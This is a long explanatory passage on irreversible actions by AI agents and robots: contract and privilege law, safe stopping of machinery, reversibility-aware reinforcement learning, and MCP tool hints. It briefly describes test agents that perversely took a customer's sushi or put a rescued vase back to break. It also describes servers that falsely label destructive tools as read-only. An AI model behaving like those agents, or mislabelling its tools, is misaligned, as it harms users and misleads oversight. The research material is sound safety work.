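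In the United States, the main rules are in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, and the software is a tool whose acts are those of the person using it. The drafters also anticipated that AI might one day let software act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

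If a human clerk had ordered the chairs, the shop could argue that the clerk had no authority to buy so many. That argument would succeed unless the shop had given the chair maker reason to believe the clerk did have authority. It is harder to make about a tool, because there is no second person who could have lacked authority.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 to cover contracts made with AI, among other things (UN Information Service, 2024). The law takes effect only in countries that enact it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to decide whose act an automated action is. If they have no such agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot avoid this merely because the result was unexpected. The law expressly covers systems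 that can respond differently to the same input, as language models do.

Countries can also adopt an optional Article 8. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the shop had bought 100 chairs every spring for ten years, the chair maker should perhaps have asked about an order for 1,000. With a new customer, the chair maker would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

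### Correcting a mistaken order

American courts can release a party from a contract because of its own mistake, but the conditions are strict. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and seriously affect the bargain, and the mistaken party must not have borne the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A court might well decide that a shop that let an agent place orders without review had accepted the risk of a mistaken order.

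Section 10 of UETA offers an easier exit to a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on the chair maker's automated ordering page. The customer can escape the order if:

1. the page gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error
2. the customer promptly reports the error and explains that they did not intend the order
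3. the customer takes reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroys it if the seller says so
4. the customer has not used it or benefited from it.

A confirmation screen is enough to remove this way out of the contract, because it gives the customer a chance to spot the error. The fourth condition can also rule out mistaken purchases of information. A customer who buys a market report by mistake can delete the file, but the drafters considered mere access to the information a benefit.

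This way out of a contract covers only errors made by people. When the shop's own agent orders too many chairs, the shop has to rely on the general law of mistake or on a procedure the two businesses agreed on in advance. They could agree, for example, that the chair maker will check any order above 500 with the shop's owner before accepting it. If the chair maker skips a check that would have caught the error, the shop can avoid the order, provided it followed its own part of the procedure. An operator who lets an agent negotiate with regular suppliers could ask for such a clause.

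### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades between programs that worked as written but produced an absurd price. Quoine's own trading program did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, placing standing orders so that others could always trade. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match, and the program stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin.

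Six days later, few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The remaining offers included some from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering ether at about ten bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04. Its programmer had set this as a fallback price for when the software had too few other orders to work from. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

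Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible". By then B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges. B2C2 sued, and four of the five appeal judges held that Quoine had broken its contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price. The majority held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of a trade. Both programs had done exactly what they were written to do.

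The majority also considered whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what its programmer knew between writing the software and the trades. Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and that he meant to exploit this. But the trial judge had found that the price was mainly there to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

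The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the cancellation. Any trader who saw these prices would have known immediately that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2's programmer wrote to Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Mance wanted the court to ask what a person who knew the circumstances would have concluded, because computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority thought this artificial, since the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check.

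Mance's approach would help more operators whose agents make obvious mistakes, but it would leave the other party unsure whether a completed trade will stand. Mance accepted that courts might have to protect anyone who had innocently bought the bitcoin in the meantime. UNCITRAL's Article 8 does not clearly settle the disagreement, because it does not specify when the other party must have known that the action was unexpected.

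B2C2 won, but the judge refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin because its price had risen so much by the time of the trial. The judge left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

The majority's test applies to programs that always give the same output for the same input. It is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because one company trained the model, another wrote its instructions, a user gave it the task, and perhaps none of them chose the price the agent offered.

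In a more recent American case, Amazon v. Perplexity, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The order did not decide whether a purchase binds the customer when the shop has not permitted the agent.

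### Moffatt v Air Canada

A company can also owe compensation for a false statement that its software made to a customer, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars. The airline then refused the reduction because its policy, stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

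Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

Air Canada was held liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it had failed to do so. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. The airline had to pay $650.88, the difference between the two fares after taxes and charges, plus interest and fees. Because Moffatt had already flown, correcting the chatbot could help only later customers.

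Another company might do better on the same facts. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because the airline did not give the tribunal a copy of them. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the decision does not depend on whether the chatbot used AI.

### Cooling-off periods in the EU

Article 9 of the Consumer Rights Directive, *Right of withdrawal*, lets consumers in the European Union withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The shop refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, but the consumer usually pays to return the goods. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases.

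Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a prominent withdrawal function, often called the withdrawal button, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. All the member states have implemented the rule, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). Under the legal text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, the consumer first identifies themselves and the contract, then presses a second button to confirm. The trader must promptly acknowledge the withdrawal, stating its date and time. The withdrawal is in time if the consumer submits it before the withdrawal period ends. Consumers can still withdraw by form or email, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*.

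The button makes the existing right easier to use, but many purchases that an agent might make carry no such right:

- Businesses are not consumers, so the furniture shop could not use it.
- Plane and train tickets are outside the right of withdrawal, as are hotel bookings for particular dates.
- Custom-made and perishable goods are excluded.
- Shares, foreign currency and other products whose price depends on financial markets are excluded, because buyers could otherwise wait to see whether the price fell.

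The right can also end early. Under Article 16, *Exceptions from the right of withdrawal*, it ends once a trader has fully performed a service, if the consumer agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose the right. For downloads and streaming, a similar rule ends the right as soon as the supply begins. An agent that ticks every box to complete an order could therefore cause its user to lose the right to withdraw, if a court treats the tick as the user's own consent. An operator can tell the agent to leave these consent boxes to the user.

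### Deadlines and admissions

Some legal acts, and some failures to act, take effect without anyone accepting them. In Bowles v. Russell, a federal judge told a prisoner in Ohio that he had 17 days to file an appeal, although the law allowed only 14. He filed on day 16. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the appeal was too late and that courts had no power to make an exception. Courts can extend many other deadlines for a good reason, but if an agent enters the wrong date in a lawyer's calendar, the missed deadline may be one that courts cannot extend.

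Silence can also count as an admission. In a federal civil case, one side can send the other a list of statements to admit or deny, and any statement the other side does not answer within 30 days normally counts as true for that case. A judge can allow the party to withdraw the admission if doing so helps decide the case on its merits and does not unfairly harm the opponent. By contrast, a company can dispute an ordinary admission, such as an email telling a customer that a product was faulty, but the customer can still use the email as evidence even if the company later corrects it.

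In Europe, an inventor who describes an invention publicly before applying for a patent generally loses the chance to get one. In the United States, the inventor can still apply within a year of the disclosure. An agent that posts a research summary describing the invention a day before its user applies could therefore prevent the user from getting a European patent, but not an American one.

### Legal privilege

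Privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. A client can waive this protection by showing a communication to outsiders, even by accident.

Rule 502(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence can preserve legal privilege after a mistaken disclosure. Suppose a company's agent sends 50,000 documents to the other side in a federal lawsuit, including twelve privileged letters from the company's lawyers. The company keeps the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the company took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Once notified, the other side must return, set aside or destroy the letters and may not use them until the court has settled any dispute over the privilege.

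The company would have to defend how its agent screened the documents. In Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe, decided in 2008 shortly before the rule took effect, a federal judge in Maryland held that the defendants had waived any privilege in 165 documents. They had used a keyword search to find privileged files but could not show that the search was reasonable.

Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, so it would not apply if the agent had emailed the letters to a competitor. In a federal lawsuit, the parties can ask the judge to order under Rule 502(d) that disclosing documents in connection with the case will not waive privilege. The order also applies in other courts and can remove the need to prove that the screening was reasonable. A company that plans to use an agent for this work should get the order first.

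Giving privileged information to an AI system can raise the question of whether the privilege has been waived, and two American decisions from February 2026 reached different results. In United States v. Heppner, a fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence, which his lawyers had not asked him to do. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and its terms gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Rakoff added that the defendant would have waived the privilege in any information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude.

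In Warner v. Gilbarco, a judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT. She relied on the protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, which is separate from attorney-client privilege. A person generally loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and the judge held that using ChatGPT did neither. An agent that copies a lawyer's advice into an outside AI service may therefore waive the privilege in that advice, while notes prepared for the lawsuit could remain protected.

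## Physical effects of robots and automated laboratories

Physical damage by a robot can be permanent even when the victim is compensated. If a robot smashes a vase or burns someone's hand, the usual remedy is money, as it often is in court for a broken contract, but the vase stays broken and the hand may scar.

### Why matter has no undo command

Suppose a robot slides a wooden block ten centimetres to the left. It can undo this by sliding the block back, which uses a little electricity and wears the motors slightly.

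Suppose a robot pours half a litre of alcohol into half a litre of water. Pouring half of the liquid back only gives two bottles of the same mixture. Separating the alcohol from the water requires distillation, which takes equipment, time and a lot of heat, and ordinary distillation can't make the alcohol purer than about 96%. If the robot had mixed an acid with a base, the two would have reacted to form a salt and water. Distillation would not recover the acid and base, so a chemist would have to buy or make more.

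Once an effect leaves the computer, as Jim Gray noted in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), the compensation has to come from outside the computer's world too. How much outside help a physical change needs varies a great deal:

| Change | What it takes to repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block moved on a table | The opposite movement | Slight wear |
| Block knocked onto the floor | A person, or a robot that can reach it | Perhaps a dent |
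| Sand scattered | Sweeping and sieving | Some lost or dirty sand |
| Cloth torn | Sewing | A seam |
| Two chemicals reacted | New chemicals | Waste |
| Person injured | Medical care and time | Sometimes a permanent disability |

As with deleted files, whether a physical action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. A robot arm bolted to a table cannot retrieve a block that is out of its reach, but anyone walking past can pick it up.

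### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a software agent between two tool calls usually leaves the files as they are. But a robot arm may be holding something heavy when its program stops, and the load could fall.

The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, describes the three categories of stop in the international standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm brakes under power along its path and loses power once it stands still. A category 2 stop leaves the power on. An arm carrying an open beaker of acid might spill it in a category 0 stop, but a category 0 stop is still the right choice if the control system has failed.

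The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that loads on lifting machines not "creep dangerously or fall freely and unexpectedly", even if the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine. Walking robots are harder to stop safely because many stay upright only by constantly adjusting their balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the power to a humanoid robot makes it fall, which may be worse than the danger that prompted the stop. ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting separate safety requirements for industrial robots of this kind.

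Chemical reactions can also become more dangerous when someone halts the equipment. Suppose a reaction gives off heat, and the cooling system removes 1 kilowatt for every degree by which the mixture is warmer than the 20 °C coolant. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 degrees:

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 30 kW | 50 kW |
| 80 °C | 60 kW | 60 kW |
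| 90 °C | 120 kW | 70 kW |
| 100 °C | 240 kW | 80 kW |

In a runaway reaction, a mixture that would cool down by itself below a certain temperature, such as 80 °C, gets hotter than that and heats up faster and faster until the chemicals run out or the vessel bursts. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which collects lessons from chemical accidents, explains that a power cut can start a runaway reaction by stopping the coolant or the stirrer while unreacted material is still in the vessel. It recommends considering a backup power supply so that the plant can safely complete the reaction, which may be less dangerous than stopping partway.

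The accident at Seveso in Italy on 10 July 1976 began after workers stopped a batch before its last step and left for the weekend with the stirrer off. Heat stored in the reactor wall warmed the top of the mixture, and several hours later a runaway reaction released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic and persistent pollutant, over about 18 square kilometres. Smaller equipment can hold heat too. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, warns that insulation can keep a powder drier hot long after shutdown, so that leftover powder starts to decompose.

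A single stop button is therefore not enough for an agent that runs physical equipment. For each stage of the process, somebody has to decide in advance how to end safely, which could mean lowering the load, cooling the vessel, adding a chemical that slows the reaction, or carrying on.

### Learning to keep a way back

Robots that learn by trial and error often reach states they cannot reverse on their own. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a score and gradually improves its policy, the rule that selects its next action. Someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. If the robot knocks its only cube off the table, learning stops until a person returns it.

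Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to the starting position. The reset policy also learns to estimate how well a reset would go from any situation, and this estimate serves as a safety check:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The system estimates how likely a reset is to succeed after that action.
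3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action.
4. If it is below, the robot drops the action and the reset policy takes over.
5. If resets keep failing, the system asks for a manual reset.

In a simulation of an arm pushing a puck, this method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. But a robot can't learn to avoid a danger until it has met that danger or something similar. The method also treated every manual reset as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

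*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reduced the need for robots to discover dangers by accident. The robot first learned to estimate the risk of future safety violations from recorded examples, such as running into an obstacle. A separate recovery policy took control whenever the risk was too high. This policy only had to reach somewhere safe nearby, which is often easier than returning to the start. In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was about three times that of the next best method, though with only three training runs per method.

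Leave No Trace and Recovery RL both struggle when a trap is too strong for the robot to escape. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) presents simulated tasks with adjustable irreversibility, including objects falling off tables, sand scattering, wire bending and cloth tearing. In one task, a moving point has to pass a region that pulls it inwards. As the researchers enlarged this region, agents using either method got permanently stuck more often. When they kept the layout the same but weakened the pull so that the agent could escape, none of the methods they compared got stuck. The test was harsher than the original Recovery RL experiments, which restarted after every violation.

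If nobody resets the scene, even a small risk of getting trapped at each step adds up. At 0.1% per step, a robot has a 37% chance of still being free after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that such agents inevitably get trapped, but this follows only if the risk never falls towards zero. One method they tested, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings, got trapped during training but later found a fast route past the region where it could be trapped, and avoided capture every time.

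Predicting an accident is also easier than preventing it. The researchers trained a safety check that recognised almost perfectly when a cube was about to slide off a table. At a difficult setting, the cube still fell in 95% of runs, with or without the check, because the arm could not reach around to block it. A warning at that point could only be used to call a person, and the check would have been useful before the cube started sliding.

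### What happened on real robots

Spilling is a good test for a safety check because a spill becomes unavoidable before it is visible. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 deliberate spills, to train a world model, which predicts the result of each action. A safety filter used these predictions to find situations in which every available action would end in a spill. When the arm came close to such a situation, the filter replaced the planned movement with a safer one.

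The researchers deliberately trained one policy badly by using a sealed bag, so careless lifting had no consequences. Without the filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. A well-trained policy dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

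The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer than the kind whose movement it had learned. In a driving example outside its training data, the world model in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) wrongly predicted that the robot would jump from the danger zone to a safe place. A filter tuned to accept almost no failures will also refuse safe actions, according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026).

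Resets on real hardware still depend on people. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a low-cost arm practise two tasks that undo each other, putting a cube in a tray and taking it out again. In 51 minutes of robot time, it made 79 valid attempts and succeeded in 58. A person stepped in 11 times, sometimes only to set up a session or answer a call for help after repeated failures, but also to fetch cubes the arm had knocked out of reach. Fetching one cube took 130 seconds. The study also recorded joint movement, because every attempt wears the motors and returning the cube does not reverse that wear.

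A robot may not detect when further practice has become useless. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without regular resets, success peaked after each reset and then declined as objects moved out of reach. Resetting the scene whenever an object left the workspace worked better than teaching the robot to tidy up, because the robot could lose objects while learning to tidy.

Coding agents have started to write reset routines. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a robot practises inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, and the routine finds the card, grips it while checking the force, pulls it out and places it ready for the next attempt. *RESETTLE* (2026) instead adds a recovery module that takes over when a warning signal passes a threshold twice in a row. Two robot policies with this module each put a carrot in a pot in 19 of 20 trials. These successes involve objects that survive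 a failed attempt, and neither routine could repair a snapped connector or a crushed carrot.

### Language models in the laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the results determine the next one. Language models increasingly write the instructions. *Labference* (2026) describes one example, Coscientist, which combines a language model with laboratory equipment to plan and perform chemical experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that running experiments demands more reliability than writing text, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

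Some agents may already be handling dangerous substances. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, one group involved moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, including metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water. These calls may have come from simulations. Claude rated the group's average risk at 4.8 out of 10. It rated the group's average autonomy at 2.9, meaning that the agents mostly seemed to be following explicit instructions.

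*Safe-SDL* (2026) reports that models frequently overlooked laboratory hazards in tests, and argues for safety checks outside the model. On one such test, LabSafety Bench, none of the 19 models in the published evaluation exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Newer models may do better, but the test consists of questions, and a model running an experiment also has to notice what is on the bench. *LABSHIELD* (2026) gives transparent glassware as an example of a hazard that is hard to see.

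Some dangerous instructions look normal. In one accident described in the European Commission's bulletin, an operator at a resin plant apparently loaded 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient instead of 20. The resulting runaway reaction burst the vessel, killing three people and injuring 11. An agent could make the same mistake by entering one wrong number in a valid recipe. A check would miss the error if it only confirmed that the quantity was a number and that the tank had room. It also needs a limit for that ingredient in that reaction.

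*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes checking each command before it reaches the equipment and monitoring conditions throughout the experiment, including during long waits. If a measurement becomes unreliable or the safety margin gets too small, the system would block further actions or follow a prepared procedure for ending the experiment safely. This fits the lesson from interrupted reactions, but systematic tests on hardware are not yet complete.

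### Simulations and dry runs

Actions in a simulator can be undone. Shaik and Venkataraman's program saves the complete state of a simulated scene, tries different ways of recovering, and then restores the scene exactly. Nobody can do this with a real laboratory bench, but an agent can rehearse a plan in simulation and discard the versions that end badly.

*RESET* (2026) builds a simulated world from a single demonstration and uses it to improve a robot's program. The programs succeeded in 97% of tests on the type of robot used for the demonstrations, and also ran on other real robots. The eight tasks included stacking cups, opening a drawer and building a tower. All eight consisted of moving solid objects, which simulators handle fairly well. A simulator that tracks only the position of a beaker will not flag a plan to pour water onto sodium as dangerous, because it does not model fire.

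A dry run uses the real equipment with harmless materials, such as water in place of the reagents. It can show a blocked tube, a collision or a step in the wrong order, but not how much heat or gas the real chemicals will produce.

Testing a small amount of the real chemicals helps, but the result may not hold for a larger batch. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface through which to lose heat, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. A reaction that only warms a flask can run away in a production vessel. In April 2004, a runaway reaction at MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, released toxic allyl alcohol while the company was attempting its first production batch of a new chemical. The European Commission's bulletin lists the accident as a failure to design the equipment for the larger scale. An agent therefore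 needs a new safety assessment before it orders a production-scale batch, even if it has run the experiment safely a hundred times in a flask.

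## Classifying actions by reversibility

Designers of software that stops agents from taking irreversible actions have to decide whether it should check only the tool, or also the particular command and the situation in which the agent gives it. For example, a reaction that is safe in a flask can run out of control in a production vessel, although the two commands to the equipment may differ by a single number. Researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning were defining reversibility before language models had tools, and some of their definitions also apply to language model agents.

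### Reverse plans

Automated planning is the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from one state of the world to another. A planner represents the world with variables, such as a robot's position or whether a door is locked. Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which change some of the variables. An action is reversible in a given state if some sequence of further actions, called a reverse plan, leads back to exactly that state.

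Suppose an agent sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. If the thermostat was at 18 before, the agent can undo the change by setting it to 18, and if it was at 23, by setting it to 23. The action is only non-uniformly reversible, because every starting setting has a reverse plan but no single plan works for all of them. Turning the thermostat up by two degrees is uniformly reversible, because turning it down by two degrees always undoes it. To use a non-uniform reverse plan, the agent has to know the earlier setting, which somebody must have recorded.

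Checking whether an action has a reverse plan can be very hard. A model with only 40 yes-or-no variables has 2^40 states, or about 1.1 trillion, and an action may be reversible in some of them but not in others. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that if reverse plans may be of any length, the check is PSPACE-hard, as planning itself is, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Looking for a single inverse action, such as unlocking a door after locking it, is much easier but misses every action that takes several steps to undo.

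### Uncertain outcomes and the cost of going back

An agent often cannot be sure what an action will do. An action is weakly reversible if, for every possible outcome, there is at least one plan that might restore the original state. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a procedure that restores that state whatever happens, assuming that an attempt repeated often enough will eventually succeed.

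*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) also considers the cost of undoing an action. In its example, an online shopping agent can look for a product, put it in the cart or take it out, order it, cancel the order before it ships, or return the product afterwards. Every action costs 1 except a return, which costs 10.

Adding an item to the cart costs at most 1 to undo. Placing the order is harder to undo, because the agent has to get back to having the item in the cart:

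- If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches again and adds the item, for a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- If the order has shipped, the agent returns the item, searches again and adds it, for a cost of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

These costs assume that everything goes well. The item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it, and then the agent has to search again. This can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper bound. Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone when it is guaranteed to be able to return to the earlier state within a set cost limit, and otherwise asking a person. By this test, the agent may fill the cart alone but must ask a person before placing the order.

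Most shoppers would be less strict. Someone who returns a pair of shoes wants the money back and does not care whether the same shoes are in the cart again, so undoing the order would cost 1 or 10. The test is too lenient in another respect, because it covers only the variables in the model. If the order was a surprise present and the recipient has seen the parcel, a return can restore every variable in the model but not the surprise.

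### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Reinforcement learning researchers wanted agents to avoid needless damage without a list of everything they must not break. One simple rule penalises an agent whenever it can no longer return to the starting state, but the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on how many states the agent has put out of reach:

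d = (1/N) × Σ (over all states s) of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. Another version also reduces R when s takes longer to reach, which penalises delays as well as permanent losses. N is the number of possible states, and the baseline is the state used for comparison.

Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both vases intact, only the left one, only the right one, and neither. If the baseline is the state with both intact, the agent can reach all four states from it by breaking one vase, both, or neither.

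| What the agent does | States it can still reach | States lost | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around both vases | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks one vase | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Breaks both vases | 1 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 |

Under the simple rule, an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking another. Relative reachability gives it a reason, but a weak one if there are many vases. Each additional broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so breaking a valuable vase counts the same as breaking a cheap one.

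The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β × d, where the designer chooses β. With β set to 4, breaking one vase reduces the total by 2 points, so the agent will walk around the vase if the detour reduces it by only a tenth of a point. The agent will still break eggs to make an omelette that earns 10 points, even at a similar penalty, whereas a ban on all irreversible actions would prevent it from making the omelette.

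The choice of baseline affected how the agent behaved. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for irreversible changes that others make. In one test world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent learned to take the dish off the belt because the customer would irreversibly change it by eating it. Another possible baseline is a world in which the agent never did anything. In a second test, which shows the problem with this baseline, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to be smashed because the vase would have broken without the agent.

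Krakovna and colleagues instead compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and projected both forward to include delayed effects. Combined with relative reachability, this avoided the bad behaviour in their tests. But the tests used small grid worlds, where a program can list every possible state, which can't be done for a company's mailboxes and databases.

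### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues proposed in 2021 that software could learn which changes are irreversible from the order in which events happen. *Learning to Undo* (2025) restates their measure, precedence, as the share of cases in which one state comes before another. Suppose recordings contain 200 pairs of moments, with a vase intact in one moment and broken in the other. If the vase is intact in the earlier moment in all 200 pairs, precedence is 1 and the change looks irreversible. If a door is open in the earlier moment and closed in the later one in 104 of 200 pairs, precedence is 0.52 and the change looks reversible.

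*When to Ask for Help* (2022) explains that a complicated world has too many pairs of states to count, so software trains a classifier to predict which of two states is more likely to come first. An action's score is an average over the states it might lead to. The classifier needs no human labels.

However, recordings show only what people or agents did, not everything they could have done. If nobody in the recordings ever moves an archived email back to the inbox, archiving looks irreversible. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous. If a cleaner replaces broken vases every night, breaking one may look reversible, although the agent cannot replace it.

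### Hints from the makers of tools

A language-model agent working in ordinary software usually has neither a complete model of the world nor a large set of recordings. Its software relies mostly on labels supplied by whoever made the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, the server that provides a tool can describe it with four optional hints:

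| Hint | Question | Answer assumed if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Might it destroy something, instead of only adding? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Does repeating the same call have no further effect? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with people or systems outside a closed domain? | Yes |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so software that follows them treats any unlabelled tool, even a calculator, as if it might delete files and contact outside parties. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own account of the hints, many servers supply none, and the programs that run agents vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

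Those programs mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But none of the four questions is whether anyone can undo the action. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable* defines a non-destructive tool as one that makes only additive updates. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, so the maker of an email tool could honestly mark it as non-destructive. Moving a file to a trash folder might count as destructive, even though the user can restore it with one click.

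A server can also give false hints, for example by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. During the review of the original proposal, one of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked how a program could use a hint it could not trust. The developers compromised by calling everything a hint and leaving its weight up to each program. Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. A company can reasonably base policy on hints from its own servers, but most programs trust any server the user has installed.

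### Five classes, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi designed their five-class scale to record what the hints leave out. Each class assumes that the call succeeds as requested.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
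| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result, as with a disclosure | Never act without authorisation |

The researchers drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers with AI assistance. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The R4 tools make up 21% of the total and 57% of the 203 tools that change anything. These shares are high partly because a tool's basic label reflects the broadest effect it can have, even if most calls to it do less.

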